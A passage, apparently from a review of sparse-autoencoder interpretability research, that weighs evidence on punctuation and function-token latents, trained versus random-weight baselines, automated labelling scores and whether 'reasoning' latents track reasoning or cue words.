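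All the activations in that experiment come from full stops, so anyone who looked only at where these latents fire would label every one of them "full stop". The latents differ in the sentence content they respond to. Because the full stop is constant in this experiment, b_dec can supply it without any latent, whereas an ordinary dictionary also has to reconstruct thousands of other tokens. The experiment shows that latents for sentence content can form at full stops, but not how many of the punctuation latents in an ordinary dictionary encode sentence content.

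### Does the model use what it stores there?

McCoy and colleagues point out that their decoder is a new network, so its success does not show that the language model uses the full stop in the same way. Showing this would require intervening on the model itself.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the activations of all full stops and the question mark to zero. In a separate test, they set the activations of every other token to zero instead. The marks are necessary if accuracy collapses in the first test, and sufficient if it stays high in the second. They were both necessary and sufficient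 in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one DeepSeek layer and in no Gemma layer.

The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks. In the last five layers, the question mark alone produces it. The question mark ends the prompt, so the model presumably predicts its answer from that position, and any token there would be necessary and sufficient in those layers.

Swapping activations between prompts gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues took pairs of prompts, such as one beginning "Dave is nice." and another beginning "Ben is purple." They replaced the full stop's activation in the first prompt with the one from the second, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In GPT-2, the swap worked best at layer 4. In the DeepSeek model, it produced the answer that fits the second prompt about 60% of the time at layer 4, against about 20% at most other layers. Swapping the words of the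 sentence worked in early layers, but its effect fell sharply by about layer 4. This is consistent with the model moving the sentence's content to the full stop at around that layer. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

All three models had been trained on short factual sentences that end in full stops, which may have led GPT-2 and DeepSeek to rely on the marks more than they would in ordinary text.

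Razzhigaev and colleagues used the cruder method of deleting tokens from the text. They tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong, in which a few facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose. Accuracy before deletion was between 36% and 43%. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the four models.

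| Deleted from the text | Loss on MMLU (percentage points) | Loss on BABILong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Common function words | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Function words and punctuation | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 2.4 | 4.5 |

Punctuation matters more in the long texts, which fits the idea that it stores context. But deleting it also removes the boundaries between sentences, and deleting function words can change the meaning. The last row shows a test meant to avoid these problems, in which GPT-4o was told to delete a token only if the meaning stayed the same. On BABILong, however, two of the four models did worse after these selective deletions than after the deletion of all function words and punctuation. If accuracy depended on how many context-storing tokens remained, they should have done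 better. Much of the loss in every row may occur because the damaged text is unfamiliar to the models, and the study has no comparison that deletes the same number of nouns or verbs.

### The function-token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) of ByteDance propose in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that function tokens, which include punctuation, activate the features from the context that best predict what comes next. They also propose that learning to predict the word *after* a function token drives much of what a model learns in training.

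They define function tokens as the most common tokens that together make up 40% of a billion-token sample. This gives 122 tokens, mostly punctuation marks and function words but also digits, "people", "time" and "said".

To measure which latents these tokens activate, the team ran about five million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and used dictionaries of about a million latents at three layers. At layer 20, the full stop alone activated 51% of the latents at least once, and the ten most common tokens together activated 76%.

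A common token has far more chances to form links than a rare one, and the count doesn't adjust for this. The full stop makes up about 2.3% of the team's corpus, so it would occur about 115,000 times in five million tokens. A word that appears once in 100,000 tokens would occur 50 times. If 100 latents fire on each token (an invented figure), that word could link to at most 5,000 latents, or about 0.5% of the dictionary, however much context its activations held. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences for every token.

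The full stop's share rises from 23% at layer 9 to 51% at layer 20, then falls to 37% at layer 31. Frequency cannot explain these differences, because the text is the same at each layer. Full stops may carry the most varied context in the middle of the model, or the dictionary for layer 20 may activate more latents per token. The 51% share also means that many latents are not exclusive to some other word, but a single weak activation is enough for a link, so the share is little evidence of what those latents usually respond to.

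In the team's case studies, the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?" activates a latent for speaking Chinese, which fires first on "Chinese", and one for Russia, which fires first on "Russia". Both fire again on later function tokens. When the question is about the UK, a UK latent fires on those tokens instead of the Russia latent. A latent that fires on "the" in this context is therefore very unlikely to represent the word "the".

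The researchers intervened by adding a latent's direction to the activation of the newline that ends the prompt. The model normally outputs "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. It output the answer in Chinese when they added the Chinese latent, and "Russia" when they added the Russia latent. Adding the Russia latent also made it output Moscow State University when asked to name a university, so the latent does more than promote one word.

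These latents clearly affect the output. But the model predicts the first token of its answer at the final newline, and the team had chosen both the layer and the latents because they worked at that position. Adding the same latents to a noun might work just as well if the noun came last. To test whether function tokens have a special role, the team would have to add the same latent to function words and content words at matched positions, but they steered only the final newline.

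The training results suggest why a model would need context at function tokens. In an eight-billion-parameter model that the team trained from scratch, the average loss for predicting a content token was 4.27 after a function token and 3.08 after another content token. These losses correspond to choosing among about 72 and 22 equally likely tokens, respectively. Many different nouns can follow "the", so the model has to rely on earlier text to predict which one will.

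The team's evidence that features multiply during training is less convincing. They trained autoencoders on three checkpoints of a two-layer model and lowered the sparsity penalty from 10 to 4 to 2.5 to keep reconstruction quality similar. A lower penalty allows more latents to fire, so some of the increase may come from the change in penalty.

The study supports the claim that activations at function tokens contain features from the context and that these features can direct the next prediction. It does not establish that function tokens retrieve these features in a way that other tokens do not.

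### Do models use grammatical features?

A low-level latent can also be important to the model's computation. The standard example is subject–verb agreement, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

In the unfinished sentence "The key that the guards carry", the next verb should be "is", because "key" is singular, even though "guards" is plural and closer to the verb. In the paired sentence, "The keys that the guards carry", it should be "are". The metric m is the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". To test whether a latent matters, one can run the model on the first sentence, replace the latent's activation f with its activation f′ from the second, and measure how far m falls.

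Doing this separately for every latent would take far too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. In its simplest form, the estimate is

change in m ≈ (∂m/∂f)(f′ − f)

where ∂m/∂f is the rate at which m changes with the latent's strength. If a latent for singular nouns fires at 4 in the first sentence and 0 in the second, and the rate is 0.5, the estimated change is −2. The odds of "is" against "are" would then fall by a factor of about 7.

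Some of the latents with large effects detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the clause or phrase attached to it, and later ones promoted particular verb forms. When the researchers kept a small set of these latents and held the rest at their average values, the model kept most of its performance on the task. Achieving this with neurons required far more of them. The set also included some of the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, so the latents did not fully account for the model's performance.

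Later experiments changed grammatical roles without using latents from an ordinary dictionary. McCoy and colleagues edited the internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, put sentences into the present tense. In "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective", the main verb must become "recognizes" despite the plural "astronauts". This is the same problem as with the key and the guards.

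Zhang and McCoy tested whether a model keeps track of the subject when a sentence changes from active to passive. Their prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and they replaced single activations with those from a prompt about a linguist. This changed the answer when they replaced the subject's activation in early layers or the last token's in late layers. If the model stored the subject mainly at the full stop between the sentences, we would expect replacing the full stop's activation to work best somewhere in between, but the pattern they describe has no such stage. Replacing one activation at a time can miss information held across several tokens, but a model that can store a sentence at its full stop evidently doesn't have to retrieve it from there.

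### A two-way test

To separate where a latent fires from what it represents, a researcher can vary the token and the context independently. Changing the last token of a text leaves all earlier activations exactly as they were. The procedure is:

1. Collect texts that end in a full stop, some on which the latent fires and some on which it does not.
2. Keep the full stop and change the text before it. Reword one version with the same meaning, change the meaning of another while keeping most of its words, and use unrelated text for a third. Keep the lengths similar, so that a latent for sentence position does not confuse the result.
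3. Keep the text before the full stop and replace the full stop with other tokens that could follow.

Suppose automated interpretation has labelled a latent "full stops", and the test gives these invented strengths:

| Text before the last token | "." | ";" | "because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel came three weeks late and nobody apologised | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Our order still has not arrived and they ignore us | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
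| The parcel came three days early and nobody complained | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| The lake lies north of town and nobody swims there | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The latent fires on the full stop after both complaints but hardly at all on the full stop after the other sentences, even the one that shares most of its words with a complaint. After the first complaint, it fires on the full stop and the semicolon but not on "because". The latent seems to represent "the statement that has just ended was a complaint".

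The effect of the token also depends on the context. Replacing "because" with a full stop raises the activation by 5.6 after the first complaint but by 0.3 after the early parcel. A latent for full stops alone would gain about the same amount in both rows, and one for complaints wherever they occur would fire at similar strengths across the first two rows. If one sentence in 50 is a complaint, the label "full stops" would fit every strongly activating passage but would be wrong about 49 out of 50 full stops.

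Four sentences are not enough to identify the context feature. Both complaints are negative and about deliveries, so the latent might represent bad service, annoyance or late parcels, and only more varied texts would separate these. The same table, with "wait" in place of the full stop, would also work for latents that fire on cue words and have labels about reasoning.

The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the latent. To find out, the researcher can remove the latent's contribution at the full stop and check whether the model becomes less likely to continue with, say, a request for a refund. Removing a component of the same length in a random direction would show how much of the change could come from any disturbance of that size.

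## Would the same features appear in an untrained model?

A latent can arise from the text, the network's design or what the language model has learned. A model with random weights processes the same text through the same design but has learned nothing. If sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of the random and trained models score equally well, a good score is not evidence that the latents reflect learning.

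Some latents appear even when the language model is untrained, as the single-token latents did at Pythia-410M's first checkpoint. It is less clear whether the usual measures of dictionary quality would detect what a random model lacks.

### Five versions of one model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream of five versions of each model.

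| Version | Weights inside the model | Vector for each token at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Untouched start | Original weights before training | Original vector before training |
| Redrawn | Random | Random, but the same each time the token occurs |
| Redrawn, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector each time the token occurs |

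Heap and colleagues made the redrawn versions by replacing each trained weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. Training can change the overall size of the weights a lot, so the redrawn weights are similar in size to the trained model's but have none of their structure.

The noise control instead keeps everything the model learned but gives a comma a different vector each time it occurs, so nothing in the input identifies it as a comma.

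The dictionaries used TopK with 32 active latents per token, had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Dictionaries trained on a billion tokens gave similar results for the two model sizes that Heap and colleagues checked.

### Scoring labels by fuzzing

Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each dictionary and had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each latent. They scored the labels with a method called fuzzing, in which a judge model (also Llama) receives a label and a set of passages with some tokens marked by special characters. The marked tokens are ones where the latent fired in some passages and ones where it did not in others. The judge has to identify which passages are marked correctly.

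If a latent is labeled "the word *papers*", a correct example marks "papers" in the sentence "The court wanted the papers by Friday", while an incorrect one might mark "court". Any judge should easily tell these apart. If the label were "references to legal obligation", both marks would look plausible.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the judge rates a correct example higher than an incorrect one. Ten examples of each kind make 100 pairs, and if the correct example gets the higher rating in 93 of them, the score is 0.93. A judge that guessed would score about 0.5.

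### Where the scores overlap

At 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing results for the trained model and its three random versions overlap, while the noise control stays near chance. Results are similar for many of the smaller models, although random versions of the smallest scored relatively low. A related test, in which the judge only determines whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent, also gave similar results for trained and random models.

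Reconstruction accuracy doesn't separate trained models from random ones well either. In many settings, the dictionaries rebuilt the activations of both about equally accurately. Another common measure is how much worse the language model's predictions become when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions. This measure is useless here because a random model predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

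The noise control is the most informative part of the comparison. It has the trained weights and still scores near chance, while models with random weights score well as long as each token keeps a constant vector. High fuzzing scores therefore seem to depend much more on token identity than on learned computation. (The control is not a perfectly clean test, because a trained model that receives noise can hardly carry out the computations it learned.)

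The fuzzing score also doesn't reflect differences between dictionaries for the same model. Heap and colleagues trained very small dictionaries for the one-billion-parameter Pythia. These had two latents for each number in an activation and four active latents per token. They reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard dictionaries, but their labels scored about as well.

### Token entropy

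Heap and colleagues expected the random models to produce simpler latents, so they also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For the passages that activate a latent most strongly, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Here are three invented latents:

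| Latent | Where its activation falls | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "papers" 90%, "paper" 10% | 0.47 bits |
| A topic | "funeral", "burial", "coffin", "mourners", 25% each | 2 bits |
| No pattern | "the", "taxes", "wi", "-", 25% each | 2 bits |

The measure can't distinguish the second latent from the third, but the fuzzing score can, because no label would predict where the third fires. Low entropy is also ambiguous, because a latent for complaints that fires only on full stops has zero entropy, as does a latent for full stops in general.

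In the trained models, token entropy rises with depth, as expected if later layers have fewer latents tied to a single token. In the random models, entropy is usually lower, and the latents do not become more complex in later layers. The noise control has high entropy throughout.

Heap and colleagues also published a few randomly drawn latents from the largest model. The table lists those from layers 12 and 16 for the trained model and for the redrawn version that keeps the trained embeddings. (All the published entropies for single latents are below 1, presumably because of a different scale from the bits above.)

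| Model | Layer | What the latent responds to | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 12 | Names in file paths and code | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Trained | 12 | Prepositions, often Spanish or Italian | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Trained | 16 | Numbers, as in street addresses | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained | 16 | Funerals and memorials, with some unrelated words | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | 12 | "hand" | 0.03 | 0.92 |
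| Random | 12 | "unted", as in "haunted" | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Random | 16 | "record" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random | 16 | "blind" | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The four trained latents and the four random ones have similar average scores (0.91 and 0.87) but different average entropies (0.39 and 0.05). Four latents of each kind are too few to prove much, but they fit the pattern in the larger sample, where the random models' latents scored worse the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels.

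The labels in this small sample can also mislead. The label for "hand" describes body parts and objects held in the hand, but most of the published examples are the phrase "on the other hand", so a reader who saw only the label and its score might think the random model had a concept of the human body. The label for "unted" describes a different fragment, "ol", which hardly fits examples such as "undaunted" and "haunted", yet it scored 0.93.

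### Why random weights can give readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve, or that random networks may add sparse structure of their own. They leave open which cause matters more.

The first idea is easiest to see with a single matrix. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few features from a long list, plus some noise:

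x = Dz + noise

Here z says which features are present and how strongly, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The same few features are present, with the same strengths in z, but their directions change from the columns of D to the columns of WD. A dictionary trained on Wx can learn the new directions just as one trained on x could learn the old ones, provided that W doesn't make the directions of different features too similar.

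A transformer also has non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small random network with a ReLU. The outputs still fell along distinct arms, with even fewer points between them than in the inputs. This suggested that random networks might sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

To test the second idea, they made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. An autoencoder needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer network. The output of such a network apparently looks fairly sparse whatever the input.

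They then tried GloVe vectors, an older kind of trained word vector. These were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matched noise, though by a smaller margin than with the artificial data, and both became easier after passing through a random network.

The second effect, in which a random network turns noise into sparse activations, can explain good reconstruction. It doesn't obviously explain good labels, because nobody can write a label that predicts activations if they have no connection with the text. Preserved token identity explains both. It should also survive more easily in a transformer than in these small networks, because the token's first vector stays in the residual stream's running sum. Testing a version of the model with random weights throughout and a new random vector at each occurrence of a token would help to separate the two causes.

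The argument also suggests that some low-level features need training, though the simplest do not. A latent for "the" requires only that the word have a constant vector. A latent for determiners requires "the", "a" and "every" to have similar vectors, and random vectors are similar only by chance. In the version that keeps the trained embeddings, some of that similarity is already present because those embeddings reflect word class.

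### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the February 2026 paper that tested feature recovery on artificial activations, also has a comparison with random baselines. Here the language model is fully trained, and the researchers randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
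- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

They compared these with ordinary autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens and several autoencoder designs. They evaluated the autoencoders on reconstruction, automated interpretation and two tasks that test for particular information.

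In *sparse probing*, a simple classifier uses the single latent that best separates positive from negative examples to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Random guessing scores 0.5. In *causal editing*, the researchers take a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latents on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

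These results are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for predicting the average activation every time.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
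| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretation, a judge used each label to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, so good results on these tests are not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. "Match" overstates their results. The claim compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each task, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across the three layers, statistical tests favoured the fully trained autoencoders in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish that the two are equal, because there were only three training runs per setting.

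Some of the close results in causal editing are also uninformative. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get full credit for leaving the other attributes unchanged and none for changing the right one. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen-decoder version for Llama failed, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of exactly 0.5, but still scored 0.49 on editing.

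### How random are the baselines?

The most successful baseline is also the least random, because training can still change its directions a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can turn that component toward a real feature, which gives the direction a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

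Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random starting direction. This rules out a close match but not a partial one. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible learned component to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and probing to 0.64, while editing fell only to 0.68. At least for editing, this result supports their view better than the main result does.

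With either frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn. Automated interpretation depends on where a latent fires, which the encoder alone determines. A latent can therefore learn to fire on expressions of kindness even if its decoder direction is random, and an accurate label for it would not be due to chance.

The frozen encoder is the right baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. A 2023 post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, likewise found that learned latents got better automated scores than random directions. Giving the random directions a threshold like that of the learned latents did not noticeably improve their scores.

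These baselines all use activations from trained language models, so even a random encoder direction may respond to something the model has learned. They therefore cannot show whether a feature would appear in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores require a trained language model, while Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they require a fully trained autoencoder.

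### Where trained and random models differ

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers compared their trained one-layer transformer with a random model, which they made by shuffling the entries of each of its weight matrices. The shuffled model's dictionary had many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span", "file" and the full stop. Its other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly.

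In the original results, human ratings favoured the trained model, but the *shuffled* model's latents had the higher median score in the automated test. Heap and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as a case where automated scores distinguished trained from random models.

Anthropic's researchers found the reason by separating the single-token latents from the rest. They counted a latent as single-token if its strongest activation fell on the same token in all 20 of its top examples. The shuffled model had more of these, and they fired more consistently on the same token, even when they fired weakly. Among the other latents, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model scored about as badly as individual neurons. The shuffled model's simpler latents had therefore raised its average score across all latents.

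Another test measured how accurately a latent's label predicts which output tokens the latent promotes. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents and 0.5, the chance level, for the shuffled model's. With random output weights, a latent for "file" is no more likely to promote words that follow "file" than any other words.

Heap and colleagues mention further counter-evidence from board games. In earlier work, dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They reply that language is unusual, because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and its appearance gives information about the meaning of the text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol in the record of the game. Chess is therefore a harder test for a random model, because recognising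 the latest token is not enough to get a good result.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned features. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. They tested one family of models on one collection of text and used one labelling model. An earlier version of their paper had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

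Korznikov and colleagues list that earlier version as evidence that autoencoders find "spurious features" in models with no learned structure. "Spurious" seems the wrong word for single-token latents. A random model gives "papers" its own vector and carries traces of it from layer to layer, so a latent for "papers" accurately describes what the model represents. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that latent as evidence that the model had learned something about papers.

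## Do these findings undermine the claim that features are human-meaningful?

The random model's latent for "papers" has an accurate label that anyone can understand, but whether it is "human-meaningful" depends on what the phrase means. The first papers on sparse autoencoders argued mainly that latents are easier to describe than neurons. Some later work assumes much more, for example that a single latent can represent a model's reasoning. The evidence about commas, common words and positions is a serious problem for that assumption but has little bearing on the earlier claim.

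### What researchers claimed in 2023 and 2024

Three papers from these years argued that latents are interpretable. Their results are now dated, because the papers studied models that are old by today's standards and used even older tools to write and score most of the labels.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on small Pythia models. GPT-4 labelled each latent from five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict how strongly the latent fired on each token of ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The researchers scored 150 latents and compared them with 150 directions from each of several other methods, including random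 directions. The latents scored far better in the early layers, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

The paper lists the first five latents of the layer-1 dictionary. Their order is arbitrary, so they are roughly a random sample.

| Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
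| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The two highest scores belong to labels about particular characters, while the only label that names a subject scores 0.19. Five latents can't establish a trend, but there is reason to expect one, because a score based on predictable firing will tend to be higher for low-level latents. GPT-3.5 can find every "5" in a fragment without understanding the text, but in a court report it has to decide word by word what counts as a legal term.

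Bricken and colleagues also had one team member rate 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activating passages and the promoted output tokens, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

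This is good evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons, although the only rater was part of the team. It is not evidence that latents are semantic, because a latent that fires on commas and promotes words that often follow them could get full marks on every part of the rubric.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet. They started from concepts and looked for matching latents, and found some for subjects as specific as individual London boroughs. But such a search can't show what share of the dictionary is conceptual, because it leaves out the latents that match none of the chosen concepts.

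### Four claims behind the word "interpretable"

A latent can be meaningful to people in at least four ways, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

| Claim | How to test it | A latent that fires on every comma and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| A person can describe when it fires | Check whether the description fits the tokens on which it fires | Passes |
| The description also excludes the cases where it stays silent | Look for tokens that fit the description but don't activate it | Passes |
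| It tracks a concept and not a wording | Reword the text, then keep the words and change the meaning | Fails |
| The model uses it | Change the latent and measure the effect on the output | Unknown until someone tests it |

For the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, the description "Arabic script" meets the first claim but not the second. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, so the description fits the latent's firing well. Yet in a set of random examples, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and a different latent did. A description that met the second claim would have to exclude that prefix.

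Cunningham and colleagues found a similar gap in a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. It misses the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't", which other latents cover. Someone who checked only where the first latent fires would not notice the missing cases.

The comma latent has no such gaps. It fails the third test because rewriting "tea, coffee and milk" as "tea and coffee and milk" turns it off without changing the meaning. A latent can therefore be perfectly interpretable in the sense the early ratings measured without being semantic.

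A model can use latents that don't follow a topic. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe latent's contribution, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token, so the model was using that latent. It also uses latents for singular and plural subjects, which don't follow a topic either.

How much the third claim matters depends on what the latents are used for. Cunningham and colleagues describe the hope of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. Suppose the list contained a latent labelled "deception" that really responded to a few telltale phrases. The list would look complete, but deception phrased differently would not activate the latent. This would not be a problem for someone who only wants to know why a model wrote "s" after an apostrophe.

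### Do "reasoning" latents follow reasoning?

Reasoning is a difficult case for the third claim because written reasoning has its own vocabulary, such as "wait", "first" and "let's break this down". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents that seem to represent reasoning depend on such words.

They began with the usual way of finding such latents. They took 1,000 texts from a collection of reasoning and 1,000 from ordinary web text, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

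d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The candidates were the 100 latents with the highest d. The main experiments used seven layers in total from two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, and two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. This gave 14 sets of 100 candidates.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences that activated it most strongly, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's d. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the largest effect. Adding up their counts for the 14 sets gives these shares:

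| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of the 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

In individual sets, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. Small effects matter much less here than large ones, because at d = 0.2 the inserted words raise the average activation by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The latent would then respond about equally to most texts with and without those words. In separate tests on the Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of candidates showed effects, most of them small.

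For one set of candidate latents, the mean exaggerates the effect of the inserted words. At layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with the words inserted, and 558 on mathematical reasoning, so the words appear to account for almost all of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical candidate the words account for only about a third of it. A few latents with very high activations probably dominate the mean.

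The comparison is also with unedited text, so some of the effect could come from the disruption of inserting any words. Some could also come from their position, since putting the words at the very beginning worked best for about 70% of the candidates in this same set. Inserting random words in the same places would be a useful control.

### Rewording the reasoning

The inserted words had a negligible effect on about a quarter of the candidates, so those latents might respond to something deeper. Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of them from each set to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for a total of 248. Gemini proposed an explanation for each latent and then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

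- text without reasoning that should activate the latent, counted if it reached at least half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning
- a reworded version of strongly activating reasoning, counted if it stayed below 5% of that highest activation

It could write five of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features.

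For example, one latent in the smaller Gemma 3 model fired on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It also fired on a first-person account of stocking a break room with coffee, which used words like "effectively" and "thoroughly". When Gemini reworded the sticker problem without the first person, the latent stopped firing, though the subtraction was still there. A latent for arithmetic or reasoning should have kept firing.

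Other counterexamples are less convincing. For the same latent, one original passage describes someone thinking through recent developments in AI to answer a question. The reworded version only says that generative AI is advancing quickly, which keeps the conclusion but drops the reasoning. For another latent, the text that is supposed to contain no reasoning includes a person planning how to review a novel. Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgments, so a mistaken idea of reasoning could affect every stage. The result would be stronger evidence if a latent known to respond to a concept had passed the same test.

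A latent rejected as a reasoning latent isn't necessarily low-level either. Gemini described one of the rejected latents as responding when a text splits a task into separate actions, whether the task is multiplication or packing china. Its trigger words include "separately" and "individually", so it may well depend on vocabulary. But if it kept firing when those words were replaced with synonyms, it would be a semantic latent for something other than reasoning.

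A simpler comparison that doesn't use a judge also supports the team's main conclusion. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 top candidates for mathematics were also top candidates for general questions at the same layer. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly in both collections, so many candidates probably respond to the subject or style of one collection.

### Why a recurring cue may win

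Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the sparsity penalty might favour a cue word. They write the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a direction that many reasoning texts share, such as the one for "wait". The vector g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, representing the many ways to phrase and organise the same argument. The dictionary has a latent for every direction, so it could reconstruct h perfectly if there were no penalty.

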